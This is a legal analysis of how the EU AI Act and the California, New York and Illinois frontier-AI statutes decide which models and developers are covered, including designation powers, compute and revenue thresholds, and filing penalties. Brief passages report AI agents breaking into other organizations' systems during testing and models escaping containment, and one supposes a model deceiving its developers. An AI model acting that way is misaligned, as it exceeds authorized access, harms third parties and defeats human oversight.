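As of early December 2026, no provider is publicly known to have attempted a rebuttal under the AI Act, and the European Commission has published no decision on one. Under the Commission's filing instructions, providers submit Article 52(2) rebuttals through the same confidential system as their notices, so one could have succeeded or failed without the public knowing.

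## Designation by the European Commission on its own initiative

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without the provider's cooperation. Designation either adds the model to the systemic-risk class or confirms that it already belonged there. The AI Act gives the Commission two powers to designate, and which one it uses affects what it has to show and how the provider can respond.

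### The two powers

The first power comes from the last sentence of Article 52(1), the paragraph that also contains the duty to notify. If the Commission becomes aware of a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified", it may designate that model. The typical case would be a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP whose provider never notified the Commission. Such a model is already in the class, so the designation mainly records its status and gives the provider a decision it can challenge in court.

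The second power comes from Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), which allow the European Commission to decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. There is no minimum compute, so a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could qualify. The decision itself brings the model into the class, and the Commission cannot rely on a presumption when making it.

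| | Article 52(1), last sentence | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model | Above 10^25 FLOP, but the provider sent no notice | Any general-purpose model with equivalent capabilities or impact |
| Main evidence | Training compute, through the presumption | An overall assessment under Annex XIII |
| Start of the extra duties | When the model met the condition | Presumably when the provider receives the decision |
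| Right to request reassessment under Article 52(5) | No | Yes, after six months |

A provider that fails to notify the Commission is in a worse procedural position than one that notifies and contests its model's classification. It has no right to reassessment, and it is unclear whether the Commission would have to consider arguments submitted with a late notice.

The two powers overlap near the threshold. Suppose a provider calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission suspects 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission could try to prove its figure and rely on the presumption, or it could use Article 52(4) and leave the count unresolved. The second option takes more work because the Commission would have to show what the model can do or how widely people use it.

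The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) suggest that the Commission can designate a mediocre model because a large part of the European economy depends on it. A provider designated for its model's reach alone would surely cite the Commission's own view that a model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk. The Commission could answer that the word "impact" would then add nothing to the provision. The Commission has the stronger argument on the wording, but it would be safer to choose a first case in which the model is also highly capable.

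### The Annex XIII criteria

Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account", so the Commission must consider all of them. The table applies them to a hypothetical language model that falls below the compute threshold.

| Point | Criterion | The invented model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | 70 billion |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) |
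| (c) | Training compute, or an indication of it from cost, time or energy use | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) | Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Text in, text out |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | 2 points behind the leading models at coding; works alone for hours with a web browser and a command line |
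| (f) | Impact on the internal market through reach | 12,500 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | 3 million |

Points (a) to (c) largely measure the same thing. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model below the threshold will therefore usually look unremarkable on all three points, unless its data are unusually good. But when the Commission has no reliable count of operations, point (c) lets it use a training run's cost, duration or electricity consumption instead.

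Point (d) allows different standards for different media, and the annex gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output. A model that reads and writes DNA might lead its field with a small fraction of the compute used to train a leading chatbot. To be designated, it would still have to be general-purpose, and many biological models probably are not.

Point (e) matters most for a small but capable model. In its online answers, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating the models behind AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. It calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Judging a model by its tools is difficult because the tools often belong to the product built around it. If a customer connects a harmless-looking model to a company's payment system, the model's provider may not know. The Commission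 would have a stronger case if it relied on tools that the provider supplies or trained the model to use.

Under point (f), the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. That threshold is low for a popular model, since the EU has roughly 30 million businesses. Because it counts registrations, it would seem to include firms that opened an account and never used it. It could also miss users of an openly downloadable model, which a hundred thousand firms could run without registering. The presumption concerns only reach, and a model that meets it does not automatically enter the systemic-risk class. Point (g) sets no numerical threshold.

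The annex does not weight the criteria. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act calls for an "overall assessment", so it would be risky for the Commission to rely on any one criterion alone. The Commission's case for designating the invented model would rest on points (e) and (f). The provider could reply that its model is still 2 points behind and may be ordinary outside coding. The Commission would probably win, because EU courts tend to leave complex technical assessments to it unless it has made a clear error. The same model would be a poor candidate for designation if it had 300 business users and could not work alone.

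The Commission can also change the criteria by delegated act, for instance to add a figure to point (g).

### How the Commission learns of a model

The Commission has to find a model before it can designate it. Published benchmark scores will reveal many strong models below the threshold, but not models that companies keep to themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced two confidential channels that might reveal these models, one for people who work with AI providers and another for businesses that build on their models. A whistleblower is probably the most likely source of information about a model used only inside a company.

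The Act also provides for a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90*, as reproduced by RGPD, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact point for the provider. Under *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, as reproduced by Springlex, an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

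Oddly, Article 52(4) mentions alerts on the first ground, concrete risk, but not alerts that a model belongs in the class. The omission should rarely matter, because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

An alert from the panel is more useful for investigating. Once the AI Office has informed the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, the Commission may use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". If the panel suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, the matter is whether the model is covered. Without an alert, the Commission has to ask its questions under powers that the legislature wrote mainly for checking compliance.

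*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from scientific experts between August 2025 and August 2026, when it lacked full enforcement powers. The Commission did not appoint the experts until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for most of that year. As of early December 2026, no alert is publicly known.

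### Information requests and evaluations

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Because providers have a duty to notify, the Commission can ask a company that sent no notice how much compute it used. The company should already have this figure, since providers of general-purpose models must record training compute and energy use in their technical documentation, even below the systemic-risk threshold. The main exception, for open-source models outside the systemic-risk class, is awkward because the Commission may most want to check the status of those models before release.

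A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending one. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if the provider doesn't answer the first, and a provider that ignores the second risks a fine.

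If documents do not settle the question, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 after consulting the Board. It may appoint outside experts, including panel members, and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The article allows an evaluation either to assess compliance when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk".

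The second purpose covers only models already classified as having systemic risk. If the AI Office wanted to test a model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP to decide whether to designate it, the provider could object that it has broken no duty and that its model is not yet one with systemic risk. A qualified alert would largely answer this objection, since Article 90 allows the Commission to use these powers to assess the alert. Without such an alert, the Commission could still buy ordinary access to a public model and run its own benchmarks, which requires no special power.

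A lack of staff may limit the Commission more than the law does. In June 2026, 40 of the 140 staff at the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small office has good reason to focus on the few companies that everyone agrees are covered.

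### The decision and what follows

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, although Article 52 does not itself describe a hearing. The Commission must tell the provider what it intends to do and allow at least ten working days for a response, except in urgent cases. It must also give the exact grounds for its decision. Ten working days is short for a provider that needs to run new evaluations, so it should probably start preparing when it receives detailed questions about a model's capabilities. The provider can challenge the decision in the General Court on the same terms as a rejected rebuttal.

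The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide and no transition period after designation. This could be hard on a provider that had no reason to think its model was in the class, because a model below the threshold could go from having no extra duties to needing a full risk assessment and incident reporting within a day. The Commission would presumably allow some time in practice.

The Commission must then add the model to the public list that Article 52(6) requires. Confidentiality might justify leaving out an unreleased model, but the name of a public chatbot's model is unlikely to be a trade secret.

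A provider can request reassessment of an Article 52(4) designation six months after the decision. If the Commission reassesses the model and upholds the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again. A request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation decision. The Commission has to take the request into account, but it "may" decide to reassess, so it can apparently decline.

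The best new reason would usually be that the leading models have improved while the designated one has stayed the same. A fall in business users from 12,500 to 4,000 would also be new. A mistake in the original benchmarks would not count as new, even if the provider discovered it later, because it existed at the time of the decision. The provider would have to raise the mistake in court within the roughly two months allowed for a challenge.

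### Practice in 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no designation under either power. The list still does not seem to be public, so an unannounced designation is possible, but nothing suggests there is one.

The Commission has instead used its new powers on companies whose coverage is mostly undisputed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August to some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevented humans or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

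On 11 September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of restricting or recalling models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also reports that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. That information would matter in a dispute over coverage, because the provider duties depend on a model reaching the EU market.

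By mid-October both companies had received requests about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but the AI Office found them insufficient. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security.

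Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission says publicly that it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies.

| Step | Mainly about | Coverage question |
|---|---|---|
| August requests on security, evaluators and monitoring | Compliance with the systemic-risk duties | None publicly known |
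| August requests on copyright | Compliance with the duties of all general-purpose providers | None publicly known |
| October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Compliance: containment, risk assessment and security | Whether the Act reaches models during internal testing |
| Investigations planned for December or January | Compliance: possible failures of risk assessment | The same question, through the research exemption |

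The only coverage question that the Commission has come close to testing is whether one activity, internal research, falls outside the Act, and lawyers disagree about it. Designating a model would not settle this, because a model can belong to the systemic-risk class while its provider argues that a particular test was exempt research. The companies' training compute does not seem to be in dispute.

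### Disputed figures under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediary services, offers a better record of contested designations. Platforms must publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU at least every six months. The Commission designates those with 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population, as very large online platforms. It can use the published number, ask for more information or rely on other evidence. The heavier duties on these platforms begin four months after the company receives the decision.

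The first figures were due on 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated 19 platforms and search engines on 25 April. One was Zalando, a German online fashion retailer that sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell on its site through its Partner Programme. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, a figure it calculated from the partners' share of the value of sales.

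In *Zalando v Commission* (case T-348/23), decided on 3 September 2025, the General Court agreed with Zalando that its site was an online platform only insofar as partner companies sold through it, so customers who saw only Zalando's own goods did not count. But anyone exposed to partner listings counts as an active user, whether or not they buy anything, so sales were a poor measure. Because Zalando could not separate the users who had seen partner listings from those who had not, the court held that the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million. It also rejected Zalando's arguments that the rules were too uncertain and that the designation was disproportionate. Zalando said it would appeal.

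The judgment is a risk for AI providers with poor records. Suppose a provider has 25,000 business accounts, many of them opened through resellers, and says that only 8,000 belong to firms established in the EU. If it cannot show which ones, the Commission could cite *Zalando* and count all 25,000, well over the 10,000 in Annex XIII. The provider could fairly reply that the court was interpreting the DSA's definition of an active user, whereas Annex XIII requires businesses to be established in the EU. Even if it lost the argument over user numbers, it could still win on the model's capabilities, unlike Zalando, whose case was decided by the number of users.

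The speed of designation under the DSA will be harder to reproduce. Those designations started from figures that every platform had to publish, and the Commission had to designate any platform above the threshold. AI providers do not have to publish their compute or EU user numbers, and under Article 52(4) the Commission must justify its decision on seven criteria before it can designate a model.

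## Self-classification under the state statutes

The three states have no power like the Commission's to designate models, so they rely on definitions that each developer applies to its own models and financial accounts. California's SB 53 supplied the wording, and the Illinois law follows it closely, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

### Foundation models and frontier models

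AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. If a company trains a coding model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, it might treat the model as exempt because it designed the model only for code. If the model also writes essays and answers history questions, the company could still base an argument on the word "designed", but the argument would be weak.

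The 10^26 threshold for a frontier model includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid it by training in whole-number arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for good results) or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".

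The definition still applies to one model at a time. If a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and turns it into two products, adding 1.5 × 10^25 operations to each, each product totals 9.5 × 10^25. The company has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations altogether without making a frontier model.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to pass the threshold. Because intention counts, a company that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of training, before any frontier model exists. If it abandons the run at 6 × 10^25, it presumably stops being a frontier developer, because it has not used enough computing power and no longer intends to.

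The company's duties during the run are less clear. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in terms of a frontier model, meaning one that has already passed 10^26 operations. If the half-trained model deceived its developers at 4 × 10^25 operations, the company could argue that it had nothing to report. A court might disagree, since SB 53 tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, but the company's reading is more literal.

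The words "has used" also matter for companies that modify other people's models. Suppose a startup downloads an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The result is probably a frontier model, because the original run counts toward the total. But the startup itself used only 2 × 10^24 operations, so it is probably not a frontier developer, and the statute's duties fall only on frontier developers. The statute could also be read to cover the startup, on the grounds that the compute specification expressly includes the original run, whoever did the training. That reading would also cover every hobbyist who fine-tunes a large open model, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

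Once a company has trained a frontier model, nothing in the definition ends its status as a frontier developer, even if it trains only small models afterwards. SB 53's whistleblower rules refer to catastrophic risks from foundation models in general, so they cover the company's smaller models too. For example, the company may not retaliate against a safety employee who reports, with reasonable cause, that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations poses a substantial danger of catastrophic harm.

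### Revenue and affiliates

The $500 million test for large frontier developers covers all of a company's gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales would count if the chain trained a frontier model. A company whose financial year ends in June has to recalculate its revenue for January to December.

An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. SB 53 doesn't define control. If a retailer with $9 billion in revenue owns 55 percent of an AI startup, the startup almost certainly has to include the retailer's revenue. If a cloud company owns 30 percent and appoints two of seven directors, it is unclear whether its revenue counts, and the answer could decide whether the startup has to publish a framework. A developer owned by an investment fund may also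 have to add the revenue of unrelated companies that the same fund controls. The statute doesn't specify whether sales between affiliates count twice.

Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing developer can stay out of the upper tier for some time. A new company with no revenue in 2026 could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in 2027, earn $2 billion that year, and not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Until then it would have to provide only the short transparency reports, the incident reports and the basic whistleblower protections.

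### Differences in New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026) repeats California's definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model and both kinds of developer almost word for word. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's law originally had a floor of $100 million in compute costs and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions, so a distilled model is now covered only if it meets the ordinary test.

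The remaining differences are small, but some could matter in a dispute. The Illinois column uses the text that the state Senate passed.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or initiated training; has used or intends to use enough compute | Same | "Trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model; no mention of intention |
| Meaning of "person" | Not defined in SB 53 | Includes nongovernmental groups "acting in concert" | Same as New York |
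| Connection with the state | None in the definitions | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None in the definitions |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts academic AI research at accredited New York institutions | No exemption in the definitions |

A company halfway through a large training run could argue that it is not yet a frontier developer in Illinois, because the state's statute omits the words about intention. The argument probably fails, because the phrase "initiates the training of" would add little if a company's status began only when the run crossed the threshold. The present tense "trains" also leaves unclear whether the statute covers a company that stopped training years ago but still sells its model. Excluding that company would be odd, because many of the statute's duties concern models already in use.

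The definition of "person" affects whether companies that develop a model jointly are covered. If two companies each contribute 7 × 10^25 operations to one model, the model is over the threshold but neither company's share is. In New York and Illinois, the two could count as one person because they acted in concert. California would have to rely on a broad reading of its statute or on the companies having formed a joint venture.

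The New York State Senate's text also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a body defined in the state's economic development law.

### Applying the test over time

To classify itself, a developer has to total the compute for each model, compare the total with 10^26 operations, and combine its revenue with that of its affiliates. It has to recalculate compute whenever it trains a model further, and revenue every January. The example below applies SB 53 to a company that had combined revenue of $430 million with its one affiliate in 2025. In 2026 the company's revenue was $470 million and the affiliate's was $45 million.

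| Date | Event | Calculation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Releases model A | 6.5 × 10^25 in pre-training + 1.5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning = 8 × 10^25 | Outside the law |
| September 2026 | Starts more reinforcement learning on A, to produce model B | 8 × 10^25 + a planned 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 | Frontier developer, because of the plan |
| December 2026 | Releases B | 1.1 × 10^26 used; $430 million in 2025 | Must publish the short transparency report |
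| 1 January 2027 | New calendar year | $470 million + $45 million = $515 million in 2026 | Large frontier developer; must have a framework |
| April 2027 | Releases model C, trained from scratch | 2 × 10^25 | Still a large frontier developer, but owes no transparency report for C |

The company became a frontier developer without training a new model from scratch. A developer that checks its compute only before pre-training would miss this change in status, and that risk is growing because reinforcement learning can now use a large share of total compute.

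California's framework duty has no grace period. On 1 January the company in the example may not have closed its books for December, so it has to forecast its revenue or prepare a framework in case it turns out to be a large developer. An acquisition could also trigger the duty in the middle of a year. If a corporation with $40 billion in revenue took control of a frontier developer in June, the two would immediately be affiliates, and their combined revenue for the previous year would be far above the limit.

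### What the developer does not have to disclose

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell anyone that a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that concludes it is below the threshold does not have to explain why or keep a record of the calculation. No official confirms or rejects the conclusion, and the statute has no procedure for requesting a ruling in advance.

Some of the required documents indirectly show that a developer considers itself covered. One is the summary of risks from internal use that large frontier developers send California, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue sends the state nothing unless it has an incident to report.

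The transparency report does not settle the question either. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them, but no developer has to include a model's training compute.

A company might publicly say that its model used 8 × 10^25 operations when the real figure is 1.3 × 10^26. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A false compute figure does not clearly fit any of these categories. The company's main legal risk would be a penalty for failing to publish the required documents. An honest miscount would not excuse that failure, because the statute's good-faith exception covers only reasonable statements made in good faith. Good faith would matter mainly to the size of the penalty.

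SB 53 may not protect an employee who suspects a miscount. Its protection applies only if the employer is in fact a frontier developer, and only to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the engineers who track compute. California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it protects an employee who reports to certain authorities with reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

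New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will show which companies classify themselves as large, but not why other companies are absent from it.

### What outsiders can infer

A published framework is good evidence that a company considers itself covered if it cites SB 53 as the reason it exists, but the company doesn't have to list the models the framework applies to. A framework that cites no law is weaker evidence, because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in its findings.

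Transparency reports are harder to interpret because SB 53 lets a developer include the required information in a model card or system card. Many developers publish these descriptive documents with any new model, so a card listing languages and intended uses could be a legal filing or an ordinary product document.

A developer may have published nothing about a model for several reasons. The model may be below the 10^26 compute threshold, or above it but used only inside the company, since a developer must publish a report only when it makes the model available to others. The developer may think its model is too narrow to be a foundation model. If only the framework is missing, the developer may have had revenue of less than $500 million. The developer may also be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct without an independent estimate of compute.

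Policy analysts disagree about whether any model was above the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current foundation model met the threshold, which was "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, reports outside analysts' estimates that a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Maldonado names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to exceed it.

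The Brookings claim is very unlikely to be right. Three orders of magnitude below 10^26 is 10^23 operations, which would cost about $70,000 at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used. Leading developers were spending far more. The Brookings article also counts five to eight companies as covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. If no model had passed the threshold, those companies could be covered only if they had started training one that would, and the article offers no evidence that they had. It seems to treat high revenue as sufficient, although the statute also requires the company to be a frontier developer.

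Singer and Phillips-Robins are more convincing, but they also had to rely on estimates. Analysts can infer training compute from reported chips and training time, or from a model's size and data. If a developer has published none of these, its own figure can be higher or lower than the estimate. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has not made such disagreements easier to resolve because it does not require developers to publish their training compute.

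### Who can change the definitions

In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend whether to update them, but only the legislature can change them. The review does not determine which companies meet the definitions.

The statute directs the Department to keep the first two definitions aimed at the frontier of AI development and the third at well-resourced companies. The Department must consider similar thresholds used elsewhere and align with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

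The California Department of Technology accepted comments for its first review through an online form until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It told contributors not to include confidential information and said it might publish every response with the contributor's name. These rules are sensible for a public consultation, but they discouraged developers from submitting unpublished compute figures, which would have been the best evidence of how many models the definition covers.

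The Department does not appear to have published its first review as of early December 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists a deadline of 1 January 2027 and showed no filing when last checked in August. If the Department recommends a new threshold by that date and the legislature passes an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Until then, developers would apply the existing threshold, even if it no longer matched the capabilities of frontier models.

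New York's office in the Department of Financial Services will report annually from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law. It can also make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. It almost certainly can't change the 10^26 threshold, because the legislature wrote it into the statute. It might be able to specify how developers should count compute, or require covered developers to report theirs. Such a rule would come close to a crossing notice, although a company that considered itself exempt would probably dispute that the rule applied to it. Illinois's emergency management agency will begin similar reports by January 2029, in which it too can only recommend changes to the definitions.

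### Arguments for and against self-classification

Supporters of the state laws mostly defend the laws' narrow scope and reliance on disclosure. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that five or ten more states could each adopt their own definition of the frontier, and suggests that SB 53, despite its flaws, could serve as a common model. Other legislatures can easily copy a fixed number, as New York and Illinois have done.

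Self-classification also takes little work for companies or the state. A company that has never trained a model above 10^24 operations can rule itself out in minutes, without hiring a lawyer or waiting for an agency. The state doesn't need a licensing body or a staff of evaluators to decide which models are advanced, whereas the EU's AI Office has to do this with a small safety team. Companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives as a more general reason to rely on them.

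Most companies have legal certainty, but those near the threshold have less. A developer that estimates its training compute at between 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations knows the test but can't be sure of the result. In the EU, it could send a notice and argue its case. In California, it must choose between complying voluntarily and risking a lawsuit, and no official can give it a binding answer beforehand.

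Critics object that developers classify themselves using facts that only they have. The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) reports a similar objection that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, might have produced superficial compliance because it relied on developers to assess and report their own risks. The objection is weaker for counting operations, because a count has a right answer and a risk assessment often doesn't. That advantage is limited, however, if nobody outside the developer sees the calculation.

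Developers may also change their behavior to stay outside the law. Brookings reports a concern about a "regulatory cliff", in which companies stop training just below 10^26 operations or structure their businesses to keep revenue under $500 million. The revenue limit looks hard to exploit, because affiliates' revenue counts toward it and few companies would turn away sales to avoid publishing a framework. Stopping a training run at 9.8 × 10^25 operations would be easier, and legal. The public could not distinguish a company that did this from one that reached 1.05 × 10^26 and did not disclose it.

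Maldonado objects to the number itself. She sees no strong technical basis for it and argues that models with identical capabilities may end up under different rules. According to the same law review article, an early version of California's SB 1047 addressed this problem by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold, but political pressure led to the clause's removal. The clause would have covered more of the dangerous models, but it would have made self-classification much harder, because each developer would have had to predict its model's performance and compare it with its competitors' models.

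*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after the veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. On coverage, SB 53 so far relies on developers to classify themselves, without verification. The legislature did tell the Department of Technology to favor definitions that outsiders can verify, which suggests that it saw the problem. But a better definition would not be enough if developers could still keep their compute figures private. A short confidential notice of each model's total compute would remove much of the uncertainty with little effort and without a new licensing body.

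## Filing and audit duties in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also leave each developer to decide whether the law covers it, but a large frontier developer that concludes it is covered has to tell the state. From 1 January 2027, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file with a state agency. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. Neither statute requires the disclosure statement to include a model's training compute.

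### New York's disclosure statement

The developer files with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of section 1428 of the General Business Law, lists what the filing must contain. The developer must give its identity and every name it does business under, its principal address and each office in the state, and three contact people for government inquiries. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more.

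The ownership list is the only part relevant to coverage. DIGIT could use it to notice that an investor controls both the developer and a smaller AI company. The smaller company would then have to count the developer's revenue toward the $500 million test.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or the frontier model gets a new owner. A private company that raises money often would probably have to refile whenever a new investor reached 5 percent ownership. Training another frontier model would not require a new filing, because the statement doesn't list models.

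Section 1428 has no grace period. If a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2027, it needs a statement on file by 1 January 2028. The section gives DIGIT no grounds for rejecting a developer, although the text reads like a licensing rule. A company that files a complete statement and pays its share of the costs can continue operating.

### Fees and penalties in New York

Large frontier developers pay for the law's administration in "pro rata shares". Section 1428 doesn't specify whether that means equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue. If administration cost $6 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million. A seventh developer would lower each share to about $857,000, so developers that file have a small financial interest in pointing out one that doesn't.

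After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. It can also collect any unpaid assessment. A full year without a statement would cost $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the lowest revenue a large developer can have. In the example, a company caught after a year would owe $1.365 million in fines and back fees. Based on these sums alone, it would expect to save money by not filing if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 73 percent.

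The attorney general may be able to seek much larger penalties. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a missing disclosure statement, or $3 million for a later violation. The statute applies those penalties to a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. Sending a statement to a state office is transmitting it in the ordinary sense, though a company could object that section 1428 refers to filing instead. The section also describes DIGIT's fines as additional to other penalties, which supports Wiley Rein's reading.

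The daily fine applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the law never defines that term. A court would most likely take it to mean a large frontier developer's frontier model, since only those developers have to file.

### What New York's office can decide

Section 1429 lets DIGIT make rules (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT must first put proposed regulations out for public comment. It may not need a regulation to learn the compute of companies that file, however. Section 1428 requires their statements to contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could add a question about compute to the form.

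The European Commission can designate a model as covered, but no provision lets DIGIT do the same for a named developer. DIGIT could still address a developer's status indirectly, in two ways.

If DIGIT sought a daily fine against a company for failing to file, and the company answered at the hearing that its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations, the office would have to decide whether that was true. This is the closest New York comes to designation, but it can happen only after an alleged violation, and DIGIT would presumably bear the burden of proof. The RAISE Act also gives DIGIT no express power to demand records from a company that has not filed, so it might struggle to find enough evidence to open a case.

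The statute requires the department to assess a fee on large frontier developers, whether or not they have filed. The department could arguably bill a company that never filed, which would then have to pay or explain why it owed nothing. The law sets out no procedure for disputing such a bill.

A developer that is unsure of its own status may also be able to request a declaratory ruling. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency rule, at a person's request, on whether a statute it enforces applies to them. The agency can decline, and it can't issue such a ruling on a company that hasn't asked for one.

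### Illinois's filing

Section 18 of the Illinois act follows New York's section so closely that it repeats the undefined term "large frontier model". The contents of the statement, the daily fine and the hearing are the same. In Illinois, however, the developer files with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and must renew every year instead of every two years as in New York.

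The agency estimates its costs for the year and charges each large frontier developer a pro rata share, plus a share of any deficit from earlier years. The fee is normally nonrefundable. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, noted that the bill didn't specify a fee amount, and the enacted version doesn't either.

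Illinois gives its agency less authority to add to the statute, because the act has no general rulemaking clause like New York's section 1429. The agency can decide what information the form requires, so it too could request a compute figure, but it has no express authority to write rules on how developers should count compute. Like DIGIT, it could address the question of coverage only through a fee or a penalty case.

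### The Illinois audit

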